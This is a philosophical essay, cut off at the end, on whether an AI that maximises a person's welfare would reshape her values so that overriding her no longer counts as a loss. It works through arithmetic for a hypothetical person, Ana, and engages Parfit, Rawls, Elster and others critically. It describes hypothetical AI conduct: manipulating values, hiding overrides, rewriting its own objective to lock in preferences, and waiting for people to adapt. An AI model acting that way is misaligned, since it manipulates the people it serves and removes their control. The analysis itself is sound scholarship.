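# Changing what people value so that overriding them no longer counts as a loss

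## The argument, and the terms needed to follow it

Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) has only one goal, to make a person named Ana's life go as well as possible. Ana dislikes it when others make her decisions for her, so the AI has a reason to leave her choices alone. If the AI can also change Ana until she hardly minds who decides, it can remove that reason and take over. The puzzle is what, if anything, has gone wrong when it does so. It belongs partly to the philosophy of welfare, the study of what makes a life good for the person living it, and partly to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human preferences and values.

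The puzzle is one case of a wider problem in alignment research. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying the preferences people express is too weak a test, because it cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they come to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) repeats a more specific prediction from earlier work by Russell and others, that an AI straightforwardly optimised to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Ana's case isolates one preference, the wish to decide for herself, so the reasoning can be checked with arithmetic.

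### One year of Ana's life

Over the coming year, Ana's own choices about work, money and health would give her 50 units of welfare, and the AI's choices would give her 58. The units are arbitrary; only the differences matter. But if the AI *overrides* her, which here means bringing about an outcome against what she has chosen or would choose, she loses 20 because she minds for its own sake that someone else decided. That 20 is her *attachment to control*. Overriding her would leave her with 38, so the AI does better by leaving her alone.

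Suppose the AI can also *reshape* Ana before it overrides her, which means changing what she values, by any means, so that a later act no longer goes against it. Suppose reshaping lowers her attachment to control from 20 to 1, and the change itself makes her worse off by 3, perhaps through a few unsettled weeks.

| What the AI does | Welfare from the choices made | Loss from minding | Cost of the change | Total |
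| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves Ana alone | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides her | 58 | 20 | 0 | 38 |
| Reshapes her, then overrides her | 58 | 1 | 3 | 54 |

The general rule needs four letters. Let g be the gain from the AI's choices over Ana's own (here 8), w her attachment to control (20), w' the attachment that remains after reshaping (1), and c the cost of the change (3). Compared with leaving her alone:

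- overriding pays if g > w;
- reshaping and then overriding pays if g > c + w'.

For Ana, 8 is less than 20 but more than 4. Reshaping first also beats overriding alone whenever w > c + w'. So even an AI that would have overridden her may gain by reshaping her first. If her attachment were only 6, overriding alone would give 52 and reshaping first would give 54.

The second condition does not include w, which is an uncomfortable feature of the rule. If Ana minded a hundred times as much, plain overriding would be a disaster for her, but reshaping would still give 54. Stronger feeling protects her only to the extent that it makes her harder or more painful to change.

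The gain g includes only what remains to be gained after the AI has tried gentler help, which limits how often the rule applies. If the AI could tell Ana what it knows, and her own choices then gave her 55, leaving her to decide would be better than reshaping her values. The argument needs a case where Ana, even with good advice, would still choose worse than the AI by at least c + w'.

### Welfare, preferences and utilitarianism

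The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines a person's well-being as what is good for her in itself, and not merely as a means to something else. *Welfare* is a near synonym. Theories of well-being usually fall into three groups. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists that it includes other things, such as knowledge or friendship, in their own right.

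Desire theories are often called preference satisfaction theories. To have a preference is to want one thing rather than another. On the standard account, which the philosopher Alexandra Zinke gives in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a person's preference that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so. The person need not know about it or feel anything. If Ana wants her sister to recover from an illness, her preference is satisfied when her sister recovers, even if Ana never hears the news.

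The choice of theory affects what Ana's 20 stands for. For a hedonist, it measures unpleasant feelings such as resentment or frustration, so the AI has an easier method than reshaping her values. It can hide what it does. If Ana never finds out, she feels nothing and her year is worth 58. A forum post, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, sketches a world in which an AI far more intelligent than people lets them feel in control when they are not. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold raise the same possibility when they imagine AI guardians so skilled at limiting our options "that we don't notice the fences".

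On a preference theory, Ana's year is worth 38 whether or not she knows she is being overridden, because she wants to be the one who decides and she isn't. Hiding the override therefore doesn't remove the loss, and the AI would have to remove the preference itself. So the argument about reshaping is mainly about preference satisfaction, although it also works on hedonism where the AI could not keep the override secret.

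Utilitarianism is the view that morality requires only maximising everyone's total welfare. Preference utilitarianism combines this with the preference theory of welfare, so the right act is the one that brings about the most preference satisfaction overall. When Ana is the only person considered, there is no need to add up welfare across people or solve the hard problems of comparing one person's welfare with another's. The theory then requires only maximising Ana's preference satisfaction.

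Zinke points out that one can follow this instruction in two ways, by changing the world to fit the preference or by changing the preference to fit the world. A person who wants an apple and has a banana could get an apple or come to prefer bananas. A starving man could get food or come to want to die. Most people read preference utilitarianism as recommending the first way, but both count the same toward the total. According to *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, a member of an online utilitarian forum had raised this point as a question in May 2007. Ana's AI changes only one of her preferences. Her tastes in work, money and health stay the same, so the 58 means the same thing before and after the change.

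### What reshaping is not

Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Force moves or confines her body, while a threat arranges her situation so that she must comply to avoid a harm. Neither changes her values. A robbery victim who hands over her money still wants to keep it. If an AI froze Ana's bank account to stop a purchase, it would be coercing her, and the loss of 20 would still count in full. Reshaping, by contrast, can leave all her options in place and change how much she would mind losing them.

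*Deception* changes what someone believes. If the AI falsely tells Ana that her employer is about to close, and she changes jobs, she has acted on her old values with bad information. She will object when she learns the truth. If the AI had reshaped her values instead, she could learn everything it did and still hardly object. Lies can also reshape what she cares about if they go on long enough.

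*Paternalism* is more closely related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person acts paternalistically towards another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. The AI that overrides Ana for her own good meets all three conditions. Reshaping her can meet them too, and *Internal and External Paternalism* explicitly allows for this by defining paternalism to cover interference with a person's decision-making as well as with her liberty of action.

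After being reshaped, Ana barely objects when the AI overrides her. That alone does not stop the overriding from being paternalism, since not objecting is different from consenting. But if she now gladly consents, the second condition fails and the overriding is no longer paternalism. Any complaint about paternalism must then be about the earlier change in Ana.

Finally, *informing* someone can change her choice without changing her values. Suppose the AI truthfully tells Ana that her savings plan charges high fees, and she picks another. She still wants a secure old age, as she did before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws this distinction between preferences that change because people learn something and genuine changes of value, which can come about through drift, an act of will or a deeper transformation.

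The distinction can be hard to apply. If the AI gives Ana accurate accounts of people who handed over their decisions and were content, and after some thought she stops caring who decides, she has learned something. But her values have also changed, so by the definition above the AI has reshaped her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes a related worry, that choosing which accurate facts to present might itself be manipulative. The other extreme is what the same entry calls global manipulation, which reprograms most or all of a person's mental states by directly engineering the brain or by brainwashing.

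"Reshaping" covers this whole range. It refers to a result, whether or not the means were legitimate, so the term does not imply blame. Values can also change without reshaping, when people adjust their wants with no one acting on them, like the fox in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* that stops wanting the grapes it cannot reach.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument behind Ana's example has four premises.

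1. The AI does whatever yields the most welfare.
2. Overriding a person is a loss to her only because she minds it.
3. The AI can change how much she minds, and the cost of the change plus whatever minding remains comes to less than the gain from overriding her.
4. After the change, her changed values are the measure of her welfare.

The conclusion is that the AI will not leave her alone, and that if her attachment to control exceeds c + w', it will reshape her before overriding her. By premise 2, the only thing to subtract from the gain from the AI's better choices is the loss from her minding being overridden. By premise 4, reshaping changes that loss from w to w'. By premise 3, g is greater than c + w', so reshaping and then overriding her scores higher than leaving her alone. By premise 1, the AI does not choose an option when a higher-scoring one is available. No premise involves malice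 or a mistake about the facts. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise, and the inference needs every premise.

*The AI maximises welfare.* An AI with a firm rule against reshaping people could compute the same three totals, 50, 38 and 54, and still leave Ana alone. Such a rule has respectable grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism treats as very implausible the view that an act is permissible whenever it benefits someone and harms no one else, because this view ignores the means. Kantians go further and hold that we must always respect other people's rational agency, even when they choose badly.

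Zinke considers a milder rule under which we satisfy people's existing preferences and change only those that are impossible to satisfy. It would protect Ana, whose wish to decide for herself is easy to satisfy. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule, because the reasons for it seem to come from the value of autonomy rather than the amount of satisfaction. If she is right, adopting the rule means giving up premise 1 or premise 2, so it cannot be a refinement of the theory.

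It is unclear how well the premise describes any actual AI. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), claims that a large fraction of the people who develop AI hold or lean towards a utilitarian view whose central goal is to maximise total wellbeing. Even if that is true, their systems may not pursue the same goal. The commentary is also not the best evidence of how common the view is, because it was written to warn against utilitarianism.

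*Overriding is a loss only because people mind it.* Many philosophers think that running one's own life is good for a person in itself. Some objective list theorists put autonomy on the list, and Mill held that a man's own way of laying out his existence is best because it is his own. If a is this further loss, which stays the same however little Ana minds, then reshaping is worthwhile only if g > c + w' + a. In Ana's case g exceeds c + w' by 4 units, so the AI would leave her alone if a were above 4. If a were 2, the AI would still reshape her, and she would end the year with 52. Rejecting premise 2 therefore breaks the argument as stated but does not guarantee that Ana keeps control, because a large enough gain could still outweigh the loss of autonomy.

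*Minding can be reduced far enough, with a small enough loss.* This is mostly an empirical claim. If the AI could bring Ana's attachment down only to 6, she would end with 49, so the AI would leave her alone. The loss from reshaping her, c, might also be much higher than 3, because people object to being changed as well as to being overridden. Suppose Ana has a separate wish that nobody tamper with her values, and going against it lowers her total by 15. Then c is 18, and reshaping leaves her with 39.

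Zinke replies that a wish about one's own wishes is a higher-order preference, which the AI can change first. If Ana also has a wish about that wish, the AI starts at the top of the hierarchy and works down, so that each change goes against nothing she still wants. Zinke admits that this would be demanding in practice, and she notes a possible exception: a preference that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including this one, would have no level above it from which to start. Even then, she argues, the satisfaction gained elsewhere might outweigh that one violation. The reply seems weaker on the size of c than on principle, since each extra step may add to c. It also assumes that a wish stops counting once it is gone, which is a form of premise 4.

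*Changed values set the measure.* If the values Ana had at the start remain the measure throughout instead, overriding them still subtracts 20 after the change, and the change itself subtracts another 3, leaving 58 − 20 − 3 = 35. Reshaping then falls from the best of the three options to the worst.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit also challenges the premise. A drug gives no pleasure but makes a person want it very strongly each morning, and the supply is free and endless. The addict satisfies a strong desire every morning, so a theory that adds up satisfied desires over a life counts the addict as better off, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone has to start. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but leave her more satisfied over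 her lifetime. According to the post, taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would rather honour the attachments she has.

These cases are not proof. A defender of premise 4 can answer that the person who wakes up after the pill also has a life, and that nobody else's values should decide how well it goes. In Ana's case, the two ways of measuring give 54 and 35 for the same year and the same events.

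## How a welfare total counts a preference that has been changed

In May 2007, the forum member DanielLC asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai took up the question on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, online by January 2010, Dai asks what an AI would have to add up so that it doesn't just change people's preferences. The choice of what to add up also determines the score for Ana's year, which is 54 by the values she has at each time and 35 by the values she started with.

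### Two sums

Call a complete history of the world h, and let a person's utility for h be a number for how well h satisfies that person's preferences. The simplest preference-utilitarian objective is then

U(h) = the sum of the utilities for h of everyone who ever exists in h.

An AI with this objective can raise the sum by choosing who exists and what they want. Dai writes that it might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade the living to be more content with things as they are. Dai's alternative counts fewer people:

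U′(h) = the sum of the utilities for h of everyone who exists at the time of decision.

Newly created people now add nothing, so the AI has no reason to replace living people with them. To protect Ana as well, the formula has to count people with the values they have at the time of decision. Otherwise the AI could raise the score by keeping her alive and changing her values. A commenter under the post argued that even one person's utility function can change, since a heroin addict really prefers heroin to a normal life while the addiction lasts.

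But U′ contains a date that moves. Suppose Ana is 30 and wants to manage her own money for the rest of her life. Suppose too that at 60, with nobody influencing her, she would lose interest and gladly leave it to someone else. The AI scores the whole future by what Ana wants at 30. It can foresee that in thirty years it will be scoring by what she wants at 60, and will then take over her accounts. By its present score that is a loss, and it can prevent the loss by rewriting its own objective:

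U″(h) = the sum of the utilities for h of everyone who existed at T₀,

where T₀ is the moment of the rewriting. The date no longer moves, so the AI has no reason to rewrite itself again. Nobody told it to freeze its objective. Maximising U′ once, with enough foresight, was sufficient.

The result is *lock-in*, holding people to the preferences they had at one moment, even if they would have changed them for good reasons. Ana at 60 would have to keep managing money she would rather hand over. Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the people alive at some arbitrary time to shape the whole future. One commenter was less troubled, because many people alive now care about those who come later, but this helps later people only to the extent that earlier people care about them.

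Another commenter said the AI would freeze its objective only if someone had programmed it badly. U′ is a rule that yields a different function at each time, while U″ applies today's function to all times. An AI that maximised U′ would score each moment by the values people have at that moment, so it would lose by switching to U″. This seems right, and it shows that the freezing depends on how the AI is built. But an AI that maximised U′ would also score Ana's later years by her later values, so it would gain by reshaping her, which is the problem DanielLC raised.

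Dai hoped to find a way out in the economist Robin Hanson's approach to moral philosophy, which tries to include everyone's preferences, even those of people who could exist but never will. Dai asked how to weight these preferences when adding them up. A commenter pointed out that equal weights would fail because every logically possible utility function has an opposite, and the two cancel out.

### Forty years of Ana's life

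The two ways of scoring differ more over many years than over one. Suppose Ana has forty more years with the same yearly figures, and her objection to being changed subtracts a further 60 from her total, once. With the 3 for her unsettled weeks, the change now subtracts 63. That would be enough to rule out reshaping her if she had only a year to live, since it would leave her with −6, but it isn't enough over forty years.

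| What the AI does | Total by her values at each time | Total by her original values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves Ana alone | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overrides her | 40 × 38 = 1,520 | 1,520 |
| Reshapes her, then overrides her | 40 × 57 − 63 = 2,217 | 40 × 38 − 63 = 1,457 |

By the values she holds at each time, reshaping her adds 7 more to the welfare total each year than leaving her alone. After nine years, these gains offset the initial loss of 63 from the change, and from the tenth year on the total is higher than if the AI had left her alone. By her original values, she loses 63 at the start and another 12 each year, so she ends up worse off than if the AI had overridden her without reshaping her.

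Over forty years, Ana's objection would protect her only if it counted for more than 277, almost fourteen times what she loses in a year by minding being overridden. The 60 counts only once because the reshaped Ana no longer objects. If she kept resenting the change, at a loss of 7 or more a year, reshaping her would never raise the welfare total, so the AI has a reason to also change her attitude to having been changed.

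Economists had met the same difficulty in ordinary public policy. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist Frank Hahn imagines choosing to work five eight-hour days a week, then waking up to a law that orders him to do exactly that at the same wage. He thinks he could reasonably feel much worse off. Welfare economists usually write a person's utility as U(C(P)), where P is the policy and C(P) is what the person gets under it. Hahn proposes U(P, C(P)), which also counts how people feel about the policy itself, such as Ana's dislike of being overridden. He distinguishes this from policies that change the function U, such as schooling that alters how much someone wants books, and asks how a utilitarian should choose among such policies. The AI's plan for Ana is a policy of this second kind, because it would change U until she hardly minds P.

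### The addict, the pill and the bare person

The details of Derek Parfit's 1984 addiction case make it harder to dismiss. The person who gives the first injection says it will make the recipient's life go better. The recipient then wakes each morning wanting the drug, a desire that isn't painful in itself but becomes very painful after an hour without a dose. The recipient would prefer not to become an addict and will always regret it. A total of satisfied desires rightly includes that preference and those regrets, but it still rises because they are much weaker than the satisfied morning desires.

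Zinke describes an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever happens to be the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person comes to want that intensely. Putting everyone in the machine makes the welfare total as high as it can be for the people who exist. Zinke often finds this result counterintuitive, and she says the rest of her paper will not interest readers who don't.

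Both of these inventions add desires that a person never had. The philosopher Richard Arneson's pill, from 2006, also destroys the old ones. Arneson imagines himself married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would immediately replace these attachments with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, without the change itself harming him, and it would raise his lifetime welfare total. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* uses a version of this pill that replaces the taste for television with a passion for reading about science. The man who takes it still leaves Sam, but he has true beliefs and enjoys himself very much, so it is harder to object merely that his new life is shabby.

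One response is that the two lives are too different to compare. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But according to the forum post, we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to stop somebody from slipping him the pill. So if the two lives can't be compared, the AI would lose its reason for reshaping Ana but wouldn't gain a reason not to.

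John Rawls had already described someone who would find it easy to decide to take the pill. His essay in the volume that Sen and Williams edited examines a form of utilitarianism in which everyone accepts one function, u(x, y), for how well off a person is. The goods a person has are x, and the features of the person that affect satisfaction, including desires and character traits, are y. When y is fixed, people try to improve x, which is ordinary self-interest. When x is fixed, they try to improve y by changing their own desires and characters so that the same goods satisfy them better. Rawls calls such people "bare persons". They are ready to take up any new aims, and to drop attachments and loyalties, whenever that promises more satisfaction overall. Rawls thought they had lost their individuality, because no conception of how to live was distinctively their own.

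Premise 4 treats Ana as a bare person whether or not she is one. Some people are rather like bare persons about some of their preferences, and would be glad to lose a fear or an insecurity. Arneson might care more about his overall satisfaction than about Sam and everything else combined, and the forum post grants that the pill could then be good for him. But Ana objects to being changed, which is a good sign that she doesn't see her wish to decide for herself as something she would gladly lose.

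### Satisfying preferences, or making satisfied ones

In 1989 the philosopher Brian Barry replied to Rawls that a believer in preference satisfaction need not be a bare person. Rawls had assumed that such a believer aims to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry thought it more plausible that the good lies in satisfying the wants a person actually has. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the position Rawls attacked *proactive*, because it counts gaining a new satisfied desire as a benefit, and calls Barry's position *reactive*.

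The reactive view fits the usual account of desire, on which beliefs are supposed to fit the world and the world is supposed to fit desires. Altering the world to make one's beliefs true would be a strange way to seek the truth, and altering desires to match the world looks like the same kind of cheating. Dietz also cites Connie Rosati, who holds that what is good for a person must suit her. If a surgeon or a hypnotist makes a woman care about something new, Rosati says, she has been made to suit it rather than the other way around. Against the reactive view, it seems good for a friend to discover a hobby or a dish that he comes to love. And if giving someone a desire that will go unsatisfied harms her, it would be odd if giving her a satisfied one did her no good.

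Christoph Fehige's *antifrustrationism* is the most austere theory on the reactive side. It holds that a frustrated preference is bad, and a satisfied one is exactly as good as no preference at all. Fehige set it out in a paper in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998), whose editors state their belief that morality is all about welfare and welfare all about preferences. So he shares the preference utilitarian's starting point. In his example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman named Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Fehige asks whether this has done her a favour. If it hasn't, Parfit's injection does no good either. Each morning a desire is created and then satisfied, which adds nothing to welfare, and the regrets remain.

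Antifrustrationism implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a life with one frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, but few other philosophers do.

The theory also fails to protect Ana if the AI counts only the preferences she has at each time. Suppose her tastes in work, money and health would be perfectly satisfied at 60 a year. Left to herself, she reaches 50, so her frustration is 10 a year, or 400 over forty years. If the AI reshapes her, she falls short by only 2 a year, and her dislike of being overridden adds 1 a year. With a one-time 63 for the change itself, her total frustration is 183. Reshaping her is therefore better by 217, the same margin as before. The theory would ignore new desires, but the AI only weakens an old one, and a weaker desire causes less frustration.

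Surprisingly, the proactive view does slightly better here. In Ana's figures, frustrating her wish to decide subtracts 20 and satisfying it adds nothing. Suppose instead that satisfying it adds 10 a year and frustrating it subtracts 10. Then her 50 is made up of 40 from work, money and health and 10 from being in charge, and the AI can raise the 40 only to 48. If it shrinks her wish to a twentieth of its strength, she gets 47.5 a year, less than the 50 she had. But if it replaces the wish with an equally strong wish for the AI to decide, she gets 48 + 10 = 58 a year, or 2,257 over forty years after subtracting the 63. So an AI that counts satisfied desires as a gain has to give Ana a new desire, while an antifrustrationist AI only has to remove the old one.

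A theory that protects her must therefore account for both the desire she loses and any she gains. According to the forum post, her original attitudes must still count as frustrated, and new ones must not be able to make up for that entirely. The post calls theories with this aim *preference-affecting views*, by analogy with *person-affecting views* in population ethics, whose supporters favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. One version counts only the preferences that exist now, and another counts only those that would exist whatever the agent chose.

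On either version, the result depends heavily on what exactly Ana wants today. If she now wants to run her own life for all forty years, that wish already exists whatever the AI does, so it counts in full and reshaping scores 1,457. But if she instead forms a new wish each January to run her life for the coming year, the later wishes exist only if the AI leaves her alone. Neither version counts them, so the AI may prevent them without going against any wish that counts.

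The forum post supports its position with the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. If nobody forces the pill on Arneson, then everyone treats him as he wishes throughout his life, and the desires the pill would have produced never exist to be frustrated. A commenter asked at what time we should consult the person's wishes. If we consult them at the moment of decision, we have to disregard changes in them that we can foresee happening anyway. If we consult the wishes he would have if we did nothing, the rule oddly implies that we should not warn him when he is about to eat the pill thinking it is a sweet, because he would be glad once he had swallowed it.

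Dietz finds a more general difficulty. Suppose someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may do her no good, but once she wants the book, getting it seems to benefit her. It would also benefit her if a bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming ordered the book in advance. So the new desire appears to count, and then it is hard to say why creating and satisfying it was no benefit. The same difficulty arises for Ana. Suppose a different AI takes charge of her in the twentieth year, long after the reshaping. She gets 57 a year if it decides for her and 50 if it insists on leaving every decision to her. Scoring by her original values would require it to hand back control that she hardly wants any more.

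Dietz tries several repairs. Ignoring desires with the wrong sort of cause would imply that buying the hypnotised woman her book never benefits her. Ignoring all future desires would make it hard to explain why people benefit from saving money for things they don't want yet. The repair that comes closest to working makes welfare relative to whoever is judging, so that a desire counts from an agent's point of view only if its existence doesn't depend on what that agent does now. The first AI could then not claim the reshaped Ana's contentment as a benefit, while the second AI would be right to go on deciding for her. But there would no longer be one fact about how well Ana's life goes. And since Ana has no power over the change, her new preferences would count from her own point of view, so she would have to regard the reshaping as good for her even before it happened. Dietz thinks this fits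 poorly with the concern for autonomy that made the reactive view attractive.

Dale Dorsey avoids relative welfare by separating how well off a person is from what she has reason to do for her own sake. Suppose an ambitious athlete could take a pill that would make him happy with being competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the pill would give him a higher welfare score but denies that he has reason to take it, because his reasons come from what he wants independently of taking it. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* considers Faith, a pilot who wants to become an astronaut and can. Without Dorsey's separation, if a pill would make her just as content to remain a pilot, she has as much reason to take it as to go into space. That doesn't follow if her good is what she would want now if she fully foresaw where each choice leads. Dietz objects to Dorsey that people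 who find the shuffleboard pill tragic probably also think it makes the athlete worse off, whatever his welfare score. It would be hard to build an AI on Dorsey's view while keeping premise 1, since the AI would have to pass up a higher welfare total whenever it came from changed desires.

### When replacing a preference is good

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied to the forum post that replacing preferences sometimes seems clearly good. For example, parents help their children develop new interests, and people are wise not to marry the first person they fall in love with. In a similar case from Zinke, a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, and Zinke thinks her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport, or perhaps in punk. The post's author answered Chappell that a child often discovers what she was already disposed to enjoy, and that new interests also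 serve things she already wants, such as having friends. This covers many ordinary cases, but it's less clear that it covers all of them, because upbringing surely creates some tastes from very little.

Chappell also offered a reason against manipulation for people who reject preference theories of welfare. The more someone manipulates a person's values, the less she remains the same person. A change benefits her only if the gain in welfare outweighs this loss of identity, and he thinks that changes imposed from outside usually disrupt a person's continuity more than voluntary or natural ones. This explains very well what is wrong with Zinke's machine, which leaves hardly anything of the person who went in. It helps Ana less, because she keeps her memories and tastes and loses most of one preference. The post's author makes a similar observation about love: people don't become someone else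 when they start or stop loving a person, though the change is important. The argument would protect Ana only if her loss of identity outweighed the welfare gain of 217 over forty years.

Chappell likes a hybrid view that gives some weight to the preferences a person already has and some to the overall total. Suppose Ana's original values get a share p of the weight and her values at each time get the rest. Reshaping her then scores 2,217 − 760p and leaving her alone scores 2,000, so the AI leaves her alone if p is above about 0.29. The threshold depends on the stakes, so a hybrid makes reshaping less attractive without ruling it out. The post rejects the hybrid for roughly this reason, arguing that it still imposes too much on people from outside.

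### Hedonist and objective-list totals

Hedonists count feelings, so Ana's original values no longer count once she stops feeling anything about them. If all the figures measure how she feels, the hedonist total for reshaping is 2,217, and hedonists have no second total of 1,457 to compare it with. Rawls thought that bare persons made psychological sense only under hedonism, where people can use agreeable feeling as a common measure to compare one set of aims with another. Hedonists can handle Parfit's injection easily, because the drug gives no pleasure and the regret is unpleasant. They recommend Arneson's pill whenever the life after it is more pleasant.

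On an objective list theory, the result depends on what is on the list. The person who takes Arneson's original pill loses love, friendship and achievement, and these losses count however little he misses them. In the science-reading version, he gains a good deal of knowledge in exchange. If the list contained only things like health and achievement, it would favour the AI's choices for Ana even without any reshaping, because her objection to being overridden would not count. If autonomy were also on the list, overriding her would count as a loss in each of the forty years, whether or not her values had been reshaped.

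## Adaptive preferences: wanting what one can get

So far the AI has changed Ana on purpose, at a loss to her of 63, but it might be able to skip that step. Suppose it overrides her every year and she gets used to it, as experiments on people who rationalise lost freedoms suggest she might. She loses 20 by minding in the first year, then 15, 10 and 5, and 1 in each year after that. Over forty years the AI's choices give her 40 × 58 = 2,320. Subtracting the 86 she loses by minding leaves 2,234, which is more than the 2,000 from leaving her alone and slightly more than the 2,217 from reshaping her first. The first three years give her 38, 43 and 48, less than the 50 a year she would get if left alone, but the running total is ahead by the end of the seventh year. Judged by the values she started with, the same forty years are worth only 1,520.

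### The fox and the grapes

Ana's later contentment is an *adaptive preference*, one that a person has because other options are, or seem, out of reach. The social theorist Jon Elster analysed such preferences in a 1982 essay in the volume that Sen and Williams edited. He starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If somebody then keeps the grapes from the fox, a utilitarian sees no loss, because the fox doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he would never get them. Elster asks why anyone should decide who gets what on the basis of people's wants, when the decision itself may have shaped those wants.

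He reserves the name for a process in which a person wants something she can't have, finds the frustration hard to live with, and her wants shift to fit her options. She neither intends nor notices the shift. It usually lowers her opinion of what is out of reach rather than raising her opinion of what she has, and it tends to make her wants more modest than her situation requires. Other people want whatever they can't have, like someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. If Ana were like that, overriding her would make her more attached to control, and waiting for her to stop wanting it wouldn't work.

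The philosopher David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, adds a condition that excludes many apparent examples. A teenager would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent for music and chooses philosophy. If she still ranks the three careers in the same order, her preferences haven't adapted. Her preference for philosophy is adaptive only if she now thinks she would choose it even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, Ana's preferences haven't adapted if she merely makes the best of the AI's decisions, or if she stops resisting because it takes up all her evenings. They have adapted only if she no longer minds the decisions even when she supposes that she could easily have her own way.

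### Learning, planning and manipulation

Elster distinguishes adaptation from several other processes that can produce the same preference, including learning. Sen had discussed farm labourers who are reluctant to move to the city but might prefer it once they live there. Moving a labourer back to the farm will restore his old preference if he had merely got used to the city, but not if he changed his mind because he learned what city life is like. A utilitarian can allow for learning by counting informed preferences. But if people prefer whichever place they live in, a utilitarian cannot use their preferences to decide where they should live.

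This suggests a trial for Ana. The AI could give her back her decisions for a year and see whether she comes to want to make them again. If she does, she had probably only adapted. We would learn less if the wish didn't return, because addictions can be irreversible too, as Elster points out, and a thorough reshaping of her values would presumably also last.

*Character planning* is the deliberate shaping of one's own wants. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, as the fox would, or learn to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster thinks that planning more often does the latter, and that it can make a person happier without loss of autonomy. In *precommitment*, people limit their options because of what they already prefer, whereas in adaptation the limited options shape their preferences. Some people, for example,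 marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim.

In *manipulation*, other people cause the change in desires. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to give others the desires one wants them to have. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He thinks their conduct does instil convenient values in their subjects, but only if the rulers aren't trying to. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects are content because they would find constant frustration intolerable.

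An AI that overrides Ana and waits is hard to place on either side of this line. Ana adapts in the ordinary way, but the AI predicts that she will, and overrides her only because counting her predicted adaptation raises the forty-year total. A human ruler benefits from resignation he couldn't have produced deliberately, whereas this AI could aim for it just by restricting her.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from wishful thinking, which changes what a person believes about the options rather than how she values them. The fox seems to have acquired a false belief about the grapes, so he is a poor example of adaptation. Ana can adapt without a false belief, because she can admit that running her own life would be possible and pleasant for other people and just not care about it any more.

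### Freedom to do otherwise

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that freedom can't mean being able to do whatever one wants, because a ruler could then free people by removing the wants he had decided not to satisfy. Elster replies that being free means being able to do what one *autonomously* wants, but he admits that he has no general criterion for an autonomous want. He offers a partial test: if a person wants to do something, is free to do it and knows that she is also free not to, then her want cannot be an adaptation to necessity, though it may have other disreputable causes.

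He also accepts weaker evidence. Someone who still wants many things she can't have evidently doesn't habitually adjust her wants to what she can get, so we have more reason to trust her contentment with what she can't avoid. If Ana still longed for a sailing boat she will never afford, her acceptance of the AI's decisions would be a little more credible.

Elster tentatively proposes a further condition on how preferences may change when a person's options change. She may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or begin to rank things she was indifferent between, but she should never go from strictly preferring x to y to strictly preferring y to x. In his example, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian, and ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead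 become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have called it a truly Stoic mastery of self.

Ana fails this condition if she gets used to the AI. At first she rates her own choices at 50 and the AI's at 38, but later she rates the AI's at 57 and her own at 50. If the AI reshapes her first, while she is still free to decide, the condition doesn't apply, because her preferences have changed but her options haven't. She also passes the test of freedom to do otherwise, as long as the AI takes over only after she has changed.

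### Frustration and the Industrial Revolution

Elster's main argument against utilitarianism is about Britain between 1750 and 1850. He supposes that industry increased people's wants faster than it could satisfy them. The following figures for total welfare are invented but fit his assumptions.

| | Pre-industrial society | Early industrial society | Richer industrial society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
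| By people's wants before industry | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| By people's wants after industry | 40 | 70 | 95 |

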